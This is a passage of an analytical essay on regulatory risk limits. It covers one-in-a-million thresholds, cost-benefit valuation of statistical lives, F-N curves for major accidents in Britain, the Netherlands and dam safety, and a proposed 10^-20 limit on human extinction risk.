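A moral argument also supports a fixed limit. If officials weigh costs and benefits case by case, a saving of a few cents each for enough people can outweigh one person's life. A limit prevents this trade for any risk above it, which fits Keating's appeal to the separateness of persons.

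These arguments all support a ceiling on risk, such as HSE's one in 10,000. One in a million is usually a floor, below which a regulator leaves a risk alone. A floor doesn't protect anyone, so it needs a different justification.

### The population problem

The law professor Matthew Adler (2005), in *Against "Individual Risk"*, objects to limits of both kinds because they ignore the number of people exposed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

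1. The reason to regulate a deadly hazard is that it kills people.
2. The number of people it kills depends on how many are exposed as well as on the risk to each.
3. A limit on individual risk takes no account of how many are exposed.
4. Such a limit therefore can't show how much reason there is to regulate.

Adler compares a waste dump, a workplace chemical and a contaminant in drinking water, each of which gives everyone exposed a one-in-a-million risk of death. The table also includes a much smaller group and one nearly the size of the US population. Its figures are based on the assumption that the deaths are independent.

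| People exposed to a one-in-a-million risk | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (waste dump) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million (workplace chemical) | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million (drinking water) | 100 | Almost certain |
| 300 million | 300 | Almost certain |

A regulator with a floor of one in a million could ignore the risk in every row of the table, although the bottom row has three million times as many expected deaths as the top one. Agencies can consider total deaths instead. Adler notes that federal programmes dealing with accidents, as opposed to toxic substances, generally seem to do this, and Travis and colleagues found that total deaths also influenced decisions about carcinogens.

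The first premise is the one to dispute. If each person has a separate claim to protection, the smelter's neighbours are owed a justification even though there are only ten of them. This is a good defence of a ceiling on individual risk, but not of a floor below which risks are ignored, because the 300 people expected to die in the bottom row have claims too.

A floor also lets small risks add up, as they do when a firm checks its accident scenarios separately. If an agency screens 50 contaminants one at a time, and each gives 300 million people a lifetime risk of 0.9 in a million, all 50 pass, but together they would kill about 13,500 people.

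*Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) extends the criticism to any rule that makes a decision depend on whether a probability is below some low threshold. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold back the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. Designers who plan only for that flood ignore larger ones, yet the chance of a larger flood over 30 years is about 26%.

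### Whose probability?

Adler also objects that a person's risk of death is not a single, definite number. Agencies usually treat it as a frequency, the fraction of similarly exposed people who would die. But everyone belongs to many groups, and the fraction differs between groups.

To adapt an example from Adler, suppose a chemical kills everyone who has a rare mutation and harms nobody else, and one person in a million has the mutation. Without a test for the mutation, a regulator could put everyone's risk at one in a million and call it low enough to ignore. With a test, the regulator would put the risk at 100% for people with the mutation and zero for everyone else. The risk to people with the mutation would then exceed any limit, though the chemical is no more dangerous than before.

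Adler thinks regulators should instead use degrees of belief, meaning how likely a death is given the evidence someone has. The company, the regulator and a neighbour's doctor may reasonably give different probabilities for the same death because they may have different evidence, so a limit has to specify whose probability to use.

Regulators can settle this by convention, as HSE does when it calculates the risk to a hypothetical person. That makes a limit workable, but it weakens the claim that the limit protects each actual person, since it does nothing for the people with the mutation. Expected deaths are less sensitive to the choice of group. If 300 million people are exposed, the chemical kills about 300 of them, whether the regulator describes this as a tiny risk to everyone or certain death for a few. (The total still depends on the evidence in other ways, such as how the analyst extrapolates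 from high doses to low ones.)

### Do rights require a floor?

Adler argues that no major moral theory gives a perfectly rational official a reason to ignore a risk just because it is improbable. For a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, the value of an option that might cause some harm is

p × (value if the harm happens) + (1 − p) × (value if it does not),

where p is the probability of the harm. As p falls, the harm counts for less and less, but there is no point at which it suddenly stops counting. This is still true if the official cares only about health, or gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

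Theories based on rights look more promising, because it is plausible that imposing a risk on someone wrongs them only if the risk is large enough. Adler gives a counterexample in which someone plays Russian roulette with another person for fun, using a bomb with a one in ten million chance of exploding. If the bomb goes off, the player has surely wronged the victim. A defender of a fixed limit could make an exception for deliberate risks, but Adler replies that an ordinary risk, such as driving to work, is excusable because of its benefit.

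The philosopher David McCarthy, whom Adler discusses, holds that imposing any risk of death needs a justification, however small the risk. Adler supposes that the benefits must exceed the expected harm by some multiple, m, which is greater than 1, and values each death at $6 million. There are three versions of his example:

- A factory saves $70 million a year by using a dirty process that is expected to kill ten more people than a clean one. The benefit is 1.17 times the harm of $60 million. Anyone who takes rights seriously will set m higher than that, so the process is wrong.
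- The saving is the same, but the risk is 100 times smaller. The benefit is now 117 times the harm, and the process is probably permissible.
- The saving is also 100 times smaller. The ratio is back to 1.17 and the process is wrong again, although nobody's risk is above one in a million.

This works much like the British test of gross disproportion, with m as the disproportion factor. It also removes the need to assume that some risks are too small to give anyone a serious complaint. A tiny risk gives a person only a tiny complaint, which a modest benefit usually outweighs.

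Some philosophers derive moral rules from a hypothetical contract. If the parties maximise their expected self-interest, they have no more reason than a consequentialist to ignore small probabilities. If they follow John Rawls and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, they must consider every possible disaster, however unlikely. Adler leaves open whether altruistic parties, or parties choosing general rules, would want to ignore risks below a fixed limit.

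### Saving officials' time

The best defence of a floor, which Adler accepts as a possibility, is that officials have limited time. If a quick check shows that a hazard can't do much harm, a full analysis is a waste of money. But it is hard to decide where to put the cutoff, because officials would have to do the full analysis to know precisely whether it was worth doing. Adler also doubts that a floor does much to restrain officials who want to evade it, because checking an estimate of one in a million is far harder than checking whether a car is going at 55 miles an hour.

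A rough cutoff is still possible. Suppose a full analysis costs $1 million. It can't be worth doing for Adler's waste dump, where the expected harm is 0.01 deaths, or $60,000 at $6 million per death. For a contaminant that exposes 300 million people to the same individual risk, the expected harm is $1.8 billion, and the analysis is very likely worth doing. Administrative cost is therefore a good reason to have a cutoff, but the cutoff should be a number of expected deaths rather than a level of individual risk. An agency that knows roughly how many people are exposed only has to multiply that number by the individual risk to estimate expected deaths.

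### What a one-in-a-million reduction is worth

The main alternative to a fixed limit is cost–benefit analysis, which puts a money value on everything a safety measure would achieve and compares the total with the cost. To value the prevention of a death, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to lower their risk by one in a million, they would pay $14.2 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life would then be $14.2 million, though that isn't the price at which anybody would agree to die.

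The current figure of $14.2 million comes from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) and applies to analyses with a base year of 2025. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. Such estimates vary a good deal. For example, American workers earn an extra $61 a year for a one in 100,000 risk of death, which implies a value of only $6.1 million.

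If preventing one death is worth $14.2 million, removing a risk of one in a million per year is worth $14.20 a year to each person exposed. Removing a risk of one in a million per lifetime is worth $14.20 in all, or about 20 cents a year over 70 years. A one-in-a-million reduction is worth $1,420 in total for 100 people and $4.26 billion for 300 million people. A limit on individual risk can't reflect this difference, although $1 million would be far too much to spend on the reduction for the smaller group and well worth spending for the larger one.

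### Graham's case for weighing lives against cost

John Graham, who worked on regulation in the White House from 2001 to 2006, argues in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that cost–benefit analysis can bring more protection at less cost. Suppose a limit makes industry spend $100 million on measures that cost $20 million per death prevented, saving five people. If other measures would prevent a death for $2 million, the same money could have saved 50. Nobody knows who the other 45 are, but Graham insists that the lives regulation saves are as real as those doctors save in emergency rooms.

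Graham also rejects the common belief that cost–benefit analysis serves only to block regulation. He says that in his experience it helped protect and advance lifesaving rules in a pro-business Republican administration. He presents his office as an advocate for rules on diesel exhaust and coal plant pollution.

The most serious objection is that cost–benefit analysis can allow very high risks to a few people. Suppose the smelter could remove the risk to its ten neighbours for $200,000 a year. This would prevent 0.01 deaths a year, a benefit worth $142,000, so the measure would fail the cost–benefit test. It would also fail if the whole risk fell on one neighbour, giving them a one in 100 chance of dying each year.

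An economist might reply that the smelter could pay each neighbour $14,200 a year for the risk and still save $58,000. If it did pay, and the neighbours freely agreed, much of the objection would disappear. But the usual test is only whether the winners could compensate the losers, not whether they do. People facing a risk as high as one in 1,000 would also probably want more than 1,000 times the payment they would want for a one-in-a-million risk.

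### What EPA changed in 2026

In January 2026, EPA announced in a routine rule on combustion turbines that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the deadliest air pollutants. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency will still estimate how much a rule reduces emissions and is considering other ways to value the benefits. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) quotes EPA's explanation that its past methods often gave the public "a false sense of precision".

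Joselow (2026) reported in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* that the agency planned to calculate only the cost to industry when it set pollution limits. Lee Zeldin, EPA's administrator, replied in a post quoted by ABC News (2026) that "EPA will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits". He is right that an agency can consider deaths without putting a dollar value on them. But if an analysis gives the costs in dollars and leaves the deaths prevented out of the total, it in effect counts them as zero and makes the rule look worse than it is. Zero is rarely the best estimate, so uncertainty about the benefits is a reason to publish a range instead.

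The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that using a zero value for the lives saved was "unprecedented". He said the affected air rules account for a dominant share of the deaths prevented by recent EPA regulations. Economists outside the agency still estimate the harm in dollars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion in damage. The Department of Transportation has kept its method, and its March 2026 guidance includes the $14.2 million figure.

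The change shows a weakness in Graham's case. Cost–benefit analysis can protect a lifesaving rule only while the agency counts the lives the rule would save. EPA can't drop the Clean Air Act's one-in-a-million trigger as easily as it can stop counting lives. Political pressure can still weaken a limit, though, because an agency can revise the risk estimates it compares with the limit.

### Two hazards under two moral theories

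Suppose a contaminant in drinking water gives 300 million people a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, and removing it would cost $2 billion a year. Fixed limits and cost–benefit analysis give opposite verdicts on this hazard and the smelter:

| | Smelter | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 | 300 million |
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.01 | 300 |
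| Yearly cost of removing the risk | $200,000 | $2 billion |
| Cost per death prevented | $20 million | $6.7 million |
| Ceiling of 1 in 10,000, floor of 1 in a million | Act | Ignore |
| Cost–benefit analysis at $14.2 million per death | Ignore | Act |

A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, will broadly agree with the cost–benefit analysis, because the smelter's $200,000 would prevent three times as many deaths if it were spent on the water. It makes no difference to the utilitarian that the smelter's risk falls on so few people. Utilitarianism's indifference to distribution is the standard criticism of it, and Bovens takes this criticism as a starting point in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off might still protect the neighbours.

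Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the risk. They compare individual people's complaints without adding them together. Each neighbour of the smelter can complain of a one in 1,000 chance of death every year. If 100,000 customers share the cost of removing that risk, each can complain of losing $2, so the neighbours have by far the stronger complaint.

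The verdict on the water depends on what counts as a complaint. On the "ex ante" view, a person's complaint depends on the risk they face beforehand. If everyone shares the cost of removing the contaminant equally, each person pays $6.67 for a reduction in risk worth $14.20, and nobody has reason to object. But if the whole cost falls on 20,000 people, each loses $100,000 a year. Their complaints are much stronger than anyone's complaint about a one-in-a-million risk, so the contaminant stays in the water and about 300 people die every year. If a genetic test then identified the 300, each could complain of near-certain death, and the verdict would reverse. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen criticizes the view for making so much depend on information about who will be harmed.

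On the "ex post" view, a person's complaint is the harm itself. Losing one's life is worse than losing $100,000, so the water must be cleaned. But the same reasoning seems to forbid ordinary driving, because no driver's convenience matters as much as the life of someone killed in a crash. The philosopher Steuwer also questions what it means for a theory to judge outcomes when it is meant to guide people who don't know them. For example, there is about a three in four chance that the smelter kills none of its neighbours in 30 years.

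Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live with. The neighbours would then have a complaint even if they all survived, and so would the people the water kills. This approach would probably favour acting on both hazards, as would a ceiling combined with cost–benefit analysis for the risks below it. Neither approach determines whether the ceiling should be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. That depends on how much other people should give up to protect the few who are most exposed.

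## Limits on accidents that kill many people at once

Suppose two factories each have 1,000 neighbours. The first has a small explosion about once a century, which kills one neighbour at random. The second never has small accidents, but each year it has a one in 100,000 chance of releasing a gas cloud that kills all 1,000. Although only the second could kill all its neighbours at once, each factory causes 0.01 expected deaths a year, and every neighbour of either faces a yearly risk of death of 10^-5, a tenth of the British limit for the public.

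Neither a limit on individual risk nor a count of expected deaths distinguishes between these factories. The gas cloud is a common-cause risk, meaning one that strikes either everyone exposed or no one. Some regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people.

Companies often confuse limits on the risk to one person with limits on accidents that kill many. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes firms that conclude from a tolerable risk of 10^-5 for one person that the tolerable risk for ten people must be 10^-6. But an individual limit stays the same however many others are exposed, so a limit that depends on the number of deaths can't be derived from it.

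### How an F–N curve works

The usual tool is the F–N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. To draw one for an invented chemical works, an analyst lists the possible accidents, starting with the deadliest, and keeps a running total of their frequencies:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 400 | 1 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-5 |
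| Explosion | 60 | 4 × 10^-5 | 5 × 10^-5 |
| Large fire | 10 | 2 × 10^-4 | 2.5 × 10^-4 |
| Pipe leak | 1 | 1 × 10^-3 | 1.25 × 10^-3 |

The last column gives the curve. An accident at this works kills ten or more people about once every 4,000 years, and 60 or more about once every 20,000 years. Multiplying each accident's deaths by its own frequency and adding the results gives 0.0094 expected deaths a year. The toxic cloud is the rarest accident but accounts for over 40% of the expected deaths.

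Analysts plot F–N curves on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies the number by ten. A limit is then usually a straight line that the curve has to stay below, and its slope determines how much large accidents count:

- With a slope of -1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. One accident that kills 1,000 counts the same as 1,000 accidents that kill one each.
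- With a slope of -2, it has to be 100 times rarer. One accident that kills 1,000 counts the same as a million accidents that kill one each.

A slope of -2 can come from limiting how much the yearly death toll varies, rather than limiting its average. If an accident kills N people and has a small yearly frequency f, the standard deviation of the yearly toll is about N√f. Keeping this below a constant c means keeping f below c²/N², which is a line with a slope of -2 on a log-log plot.

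### British factories and nuclear sites

HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit applies to a single major industrial activity, such as all of one company's chemical units on a site. HSE based it on one government's judgment about one place, the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that after some improvements the risk was just tolerable.

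A single point doesn't set a limit for accidents that kill 10 people or 500. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites drew a line through the point with a slope of -1, given by F = 0.01/N, and put the broadly acceptable boundary 100 times lower. The invented works stays below the upper line at every number of deaths. It comes closest at 400 deaths, where the limit is a frequency of 2.5 × 10^-5 and the works' frequency is 1 × 10^-5.

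On a line with a slope of -1, each tenfold range of accident sizes can add the same number of expected deaths, about 0.023 a year on HSE's upper boundary, so the total permitted depends on where the line stops. The guidance gives the total for the upper boundary as 75,000, apparently in deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year. This matches a line that stops at accidents that kill 1,000 people, and extending it to a million deaths would nearly double the total. The total for the lower boundary, 520, fits a line that stops at 100 deaths. The guidance gives no reason for either stopping point.

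HSE also did not enforce the line. Its policy was not to compel firms to reduce a risk that was high only because many people might die together, but it wanted them to look for cheap improvements and make them voluntarily. Stanley and colleagues report that most respondents to a 2007 HSE consultation wanted societal risk to count in decisions about safety measures and land use. The chemical industry worried that strict criteria would put British firms at a disadvantage, and by 2018 the government still had not decided how to put the idea into practice.

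The nuclear regulator, ONR, has a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) sets a basic safety level of 10^-5 a year for all such accidents at a site, and an objective of 10^-7. The basic safety level follows the 1990 Barnes Report on Hinkley Point C, which found that an event killing 100 to several hundred people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years.

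At 100 deaths, ONR's level is ten times stricter than HSE's line, but ONR also counts people who would die of cancer years later, and expects them to be most of the victims. If an accident gave ten million people 0.2 mSv each, the usual conversion from dose to risk would give each of them a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The total would be 100 expected deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. An annex to the same document warns against adding up trivial doses like this. Analysts count only deaths in the UK, over 100 years.

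ONR uses the target partly as a stand-in for other harm, such as contaminated land and the cost of cleaning it up. It sets no stricter target for larger accidents, so the same target applies whether an accident would kill 100 people or 100,000.

ONR's draft of July 2026 keeps both numbers but renames the lower one a "regulatory focus level". ONR (2026) also proposes raising some of the equivalent levels for radiation doses, in one case tenfold. ONR intends to update the whole risk framework once the government's expert panel has reported.

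### The Dutch guide value

The Netherlands has used a much steeper line, F = 10^-3/N², for hazardous plants, starting at ten deaths. It allows an accident that kills ten or more people once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 1,000 or more once in a billion years. The hypothetical plant easily passes the British test, but its accident frequency is 25 times the Dutch limit for 10 or more deaths and 1,600 times the limit for 400 or more.

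The Dutch briefing *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet* describes group risk, the Dutch term for societal risk, as a measure of social disruption. It also says the line is a guide value rather than a hard legal standard, so local authorities could exceed it if they justified the decision.

The formula applies to accidents with any number of deaths. For an accident that kills 10,000 people, it sets a limit of 10^-11 a year, or once in 100 billion years, which is about seven times the age of the universe. No engineer could show that a factory meets that limit.

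The line has mattered less since a new Environment Act took effect in 2024. *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that the act keeps the individual limit but replaces the group-risk test with "attention areas" around a plant, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could threaten people. Some authorities still want a numerical test, and the province of Zuid-Holland, which includes the port of Rotterdam, has written the guide value into its own rules, according to its *Overzicht verschillen huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*.

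At 100 deaths, the Dutch value is 1,000 times stricter than HSE's line. Yet Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, found that land use and risk levels in the two countries were very similar, and called this surprising. The similarity may arise partly because British firms have to keep reducing risks already below the limit, while Dutch authorities can approve risks above the guide value.

Other countries do not estimate how often accidents will happen. Germany instead requires a safe distance based on a set of reference accidents, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. It leaves out larger accidents, such as the collapse of a whole tank, so the worst disasters have no effect on how close people may live.

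### Dams and floods

A large dam can threaten far more people than a factory. In the United States, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers, which manage many of the biggest dams, both use a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year. Under the Corps' 2014 dam safety rules, the limit on the probability of an accident falls in proportion to the number of deaths, from one in 1,000 a year for one or more deaths to one in a million a year for 1,000 or more. If a failure could kill more than 1,000 people, the Corps also calls for an official review of the dam's risks and benefits.

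The Australian National Committee on Large Dams set a similar line for existing dams in 2003, but it stops falling at 100 deaths and stays flat from there at one in 100,000 a year. For new dams, the whole line is ten times lower. The committee flattened the line because it thought engineers could not realistically assure a lower risk, given what they knew about dams and how they estimated risks.

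The flat limit reflects the constraints of engineering, but it allows the most expected deaths from the deadliest dams. A dam that just meets the limit and would drown 100 people if it failed causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. A dam that would drown 10,000 people may have the same chance of failing, so it may cause 0.1 expected deaths a year.

| Limit | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more | 1,000 or more | Where the line stops |
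|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, industrial sites | 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | Apparently at 1,000 |
| ONR, nuclear sites | None | 10^-5 | 10^-5 | No stricter number above 100 |
| Dutch guide value, hazardous plants | 10^-5 | 10^-7 | 10^-9 | No upper end |
| US Army Corps, existing dams | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | Official review above 1,000 |
| Australia (2003), existing dams | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-5 | Flat from 100 |

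Unlike Australia's, Hong Kong's limit line for hazardous installations drops vertically at 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills more people than that is unacceptable unless its frequency is below one in a billion a year.

Dutch law has no F–N line for floods, and the one for factories would be far too strict to apply to them. In the district described earlier, the individual limit permits one flood in 500 years. If 100,000 people live there, that flood would kill 500 of them, and the factory formula would permit it only once in 250 million years. Instead of using an F–N line, the government made the current dike standards stricter in places where a flood could kill many people.

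Engineers at Delft University of Technology have proposed measuring a hazard by its expected number of deaths a year plus three standard deviations, which gives more weight to accidents that kill many people at once. A flood that kills 500 people once every 500 years on average has one expected death a year and a standard deviation of about 22, so it scores about 68. A hazard that kills one person a year on average, in separate accidents, scores about 4. Using three standard deviations is a judgement about how much worse a disaster is than the same number of separate deaths.

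### Is one accident that kills 1,000 worse than 1,000 that kill one each?

One reason to think so is the social disruption mentioned in the Dutch briefing. If 1,000 people in a town of 5,000 die on the same day, the survivors lose doctors, teachers and employers as well as relatives, and the local hospital can't treat all the injured. The same number of separate deaths across a country causes far less disruption. This is a good argument for giving some disasters extra weight, but it doesn't support any particular slope. Disruption depends on how much of a community dies, and an F–N curve doesn't distinguish 1,000 deaths in a small town from 1,000 in a city of ten million.

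A large accident can also close down an industry or destroy trust in a regulator, but the number of deaths is a poor guide to these harms. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths and still changed American nuclear regulation. An agency would do better to estimate such harms directly than to use deaths as a proxy for them.

A third argument for a stricter limit on disasters is that it leaves room for error. Regulators can count small accidents, but nobody can check an estimate of one in a million a year against experience. But the frequency is hard to estimate because the accident is rare, so an equally rare accident that would kill one person needs the same margin.

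Many people also believe that the public minds deaths more when they happen in one large accident. The consultancy Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012) says that people usually find one scenario with ten deaths less tolerable than ten scenarios with one death each. It notes that plane crashes get more publicity than car accidents, which kill far more people. Publicity is weak evidence of what people would choose, though. HSE's guidance reports that research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight in calculations, so HSE preferred to use the expected number of deaths.

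In experiments, people's aversion to large losses of life depends on how the choice is worded. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between 400 certain deaths and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths and a one-third chance of none. Both options have 400 expected deaths, and 78% of respondents chose the gamble, which risked the larger disaster. When the same options were described as lives saved, most people chose the certain result, so these preferences are a poor basis for a safety limit.

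The main argument against giving disasters extra weight is that it leads to more deaths. Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. The first removes a one in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and so prevents one death a year on average. The second prevents ten separate deaths a year. If the government weights each accident by the square of its deaths, the first measure scores 1,000 and the second scores 10. It will choose the first, and on average nine more people will die each year than if it had chosen the second, even though each of them loses as much as a victim of the disaster would have.

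Expected deaths are therefore the better starting point, with an allowance for any further harm a disaster does. That allowance could be large when an accident threatens a whole community, but it needs evidence. If destroying a town did as much extra harm as another 500 deaths, an accident that destroyed a town and killed 1,000 people should count as 1,500 deaths, rather than the million implied by a slope of -2.

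## The proposal that extinction risk should not exceed 10^-20

Regulators draw F–N lines for accidents that almost everyone in the world would survive. An event that killed everybody would also prevent all later generations from being born, and F–N lines don't count those generations. Tonn took them into account when he proposed a limit of 10^-20 or lower in the journal *Futures* in 2009. The limit is based on three obligations: the Fairness Criterion, the Unfinished Business Criterion and the Maintaining Options Criterion.

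The paper's abstract gives the criteria and the result, but not the arithmetic or the period the probability covers. The calculations below are therefore reconstructions that show which assumptions would produce 10^-20. Tonn may have reached that figure differently.

How strict the limit is depends on the period it applies to. Tonn's related work covers the next 1,000 years. A limit of 10^-20 per year allows a risk of 10^-17 over that time, while a limit of 10^-20 for the whole 1,000 years allows only 10^-23 per year. In the reconstructions, 10^-20 is a yearly limit, to match HSE's guideline.

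### Turning the obligations into numbers

The Fairness Criterion presumably means that people in the future deserve as much protection as people today. A companion paper, *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, describes a single framework for human extinction and for "premature, involuntary human deaths from environmental risks". This suggests that Tonn started from the standard regulators apply to one person's death. If that standard is one in a million a year, the calculation could run as follows:

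1. A yearly chance of 10^-6 that one person dies prematurely is acceptable. That is 10^-6 expected deaths a year.
2. Extinction would cost N people their lives, including those who would never be born. If its yearly probability is p, the expected loss is p × N lives a year.
3. Keeping that loss to 10^-6 requires p to be no more than 10^-6 ÷ N.
4. If the world has 10 billion people who each live 100 years, 100 million are born each year, or 10^14 in a million years. The limit is then 10^-6 ÷ 10^14 = 10^-20.

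The last step is plausible, since a typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years. The third step is a problem because it changes what the regulators' figure means. HSE's guideline limits the risk to each person, and none of the regulators' limits described earlier caps the total expected deaths from a hazard at one millionth of a death.

Suppose instead that each future person gets the protection HSE gives an individual, and that never being born counts as a death. The chance that extinction prevents a given person's life should then be at most one in a million. For someone who would be born a million years from now, this allows a yearly extinction risk of about 10^-12 until then, a limit 100 million times looser than 10^-20. This version fits the idea of fairness better because it gives future people the same protection as people today, rather than far more.

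The Unfinished Business Criterion limits the risk that extinction will interrupt a project. If a project needs T more years, and the chance of interruption should be no more than one in a million, the yearly limit on extinction risk is 10^-6 ÷ T. Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, describes one such project, settling a planet outside the solar system before the Sun destroys the Earth. Just finding a suitable planet could take from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of years. For a project of 100,000 years, the limit would be 10^-11. A limit of 10^-20 would require the project to last 10^14 years, about 7,000 times the age of the universe, or its failure to count as badly as a billion deaths.

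The Maintaining Options Criterion is the hardest to quantify. *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025) describes an obligation to leave future generations able to "explore their own paths through time and space". Extinction removes every option, but future generations could also survive without any. Tonn imagines a small population living in bliss on a healthy planet after its ancestors used up the concentrated energy needed to leave, and compares using up that energy to eating the seed corn. Deriving a probability from this obligation requires counting the options or valuing them, and there is no natural unit for either. For example, space travel could count as one option or a thousand, depending on how finely one divides it.

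### How the limit depends on the size of the future

In the first calculation, the limit depends almost entirely on how many lives would be lost in an extinction. The table uses that calculation's formula and birth rate and changes only whose lives are counted.

| Lives that count | Number (N) | Yearly limit (10^-6 ÷ N) |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 × 10^9 | 1.25 × 10^-16 |
| Births over the next 1,000 years | 10^11 | 10^-17 |
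| Births over the next million years | 10^14 | 10^-20 |
| Births over the next billion years | 10^17 | 10^-23 |
| Births over a billion years on a million planets | 10^23 | 10^-29 |

Tonn elsewhere recommends a planning horizon of a thousand years, and the Earth may remain habitable for roughly a billion years. The limits for these two periods differ by a factor of a million. The limits for the longer futures are "at or below 10^-20", but those for the shorter ones are higher, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

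The size of the future also depends on the risk of extinction. At a constant yearly risk r, humanity can expect to last about 1/r years. If other hazards create a risk of one in a million a year, the expected future is a million years, and the formula allows a new hazard to add a risk of 10^-20. If they create a risk of one in 1,000 a year, the expected future is 1,000 years, and the new hazard may add 10^-17. The formula therefore allows more added risk when humanity is already in more danger. Limits set as a fraction of background mortality have the same defect.

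### Obligations to people who may never exist

Counting future births as lives lost assumes that preventing someone's existence is as bad as killing them. Regulators don't assume this. Their standard concerns premature death, which can't happen to someone who is never conceived.

Many philosophers reject the assumption too. Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls the "intuition of neutrality", the idea that adding happy people to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Some philosophers further conclude that the happiness a possible person would enjoy is no reason to create that person. On this view, the unborn have no claim to survival, and extinction is bad for other reasons, such as the deaths of the people alive when it happens.

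Future people can still have claims against the present generation. Suppose a company buries something that might kill everyone alive in the year 2300. If humanity lasts until then, those people will exist and will have the same objection to being killed as anyone alive today. The Fairness Criterion is convincing in this case. But their objection is to their own deaths, not to the loss of all the people who would have come after them. If only their deaths count, and about 8 billion people are alive then, the formula gives a limit of 1.25 × 10^-16, which is 12,500 times looser than Tonn's.

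Possible people can also be given partial weight. Knutzen finds it plausible that happy people benefit from coming into existence, and that this gives others at least a weak reason to create them. Weak reasons add up to a very strong one across 100 trillion people. If each missing life counted for only a thousandth of a death, the limit for a million-year future would be about 10^-17. Doubts about possible people can therefore loosen the limit by several orders of magnitude, but under this formula it stays far below the regulators' one in a million.

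Tonn also argues for human survival in a way that doesn't depend on possible people. All life on Earth will die with the Sun unless some intelligent species carries it elsewhere. Let a be the probability that humans manage this, b the probability that another intelligent species would evolve if humans died out, and c the probability that the new species would succeed. Human extinction would improve life's chances only if b × c were greater than a. Tonn sees no reason to expect another species to do much better than humans, so c is about equal to a. Since b is less than one, life's chances are better if humans survive.

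This is a reasonable argument for anyone who wants life to outlast the Earth. It is weaker if humans are unusually likely to destroy themselves or everything else, and Tonn accepts that life would be better off without humans if they could not change their behaviour. The argument also does not establish an acceptable probability of extinction, because it only compares two prospects.

### Whether unfinished projects create a duty

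The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested in 1978 that it would be a shame for the human story to stop soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference. Knutzen lists Tonn among the writers who have made similar remarks, and tries to turn the preference into a reason that other people should accept.

Knutzen distinguishes projects with a goal from activities that simply go on. Science has a goal, which is to understand nature systematically, so it can make progress and might even be finished. Art arguably has none. It may be good for people to keep making art, but it makes no sense to ask when art will be complete. Unfinished business consists of worthwhile projects of the first kind that people have already begun. (A worthless project gives nobody a reason to finish it.)

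On this view, extinction would be bad partly because it would cut these projects short. This would be a loss of meaning, which Knutzen separates from welfare. Discovering how common intelligent life is in the universe would be a meaningful achievement even if it made nobody happier. The argument therefore works for people who accept Broome's intuition of neutrality. Knutzen also argues that the reasons to continue the human story don't come from justice. Feeding the hungry is more urgent than sending out another space probe, but justice only requires that people be treated well if humanity continues, which doesn't give humanity a reason to continue.

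At most, this establishes what philosophers call a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of something but that other reasons can outweigh. That is much weaker than a duty to keep a risk below 10^-20 no matter what we must give up to meet it. It is also unclear to whom anyone would owe such a duty. Past scientists might have a claim that others should continue their work, but Knutzen is sceptical of appeals to the sacrifices of earlier generations.

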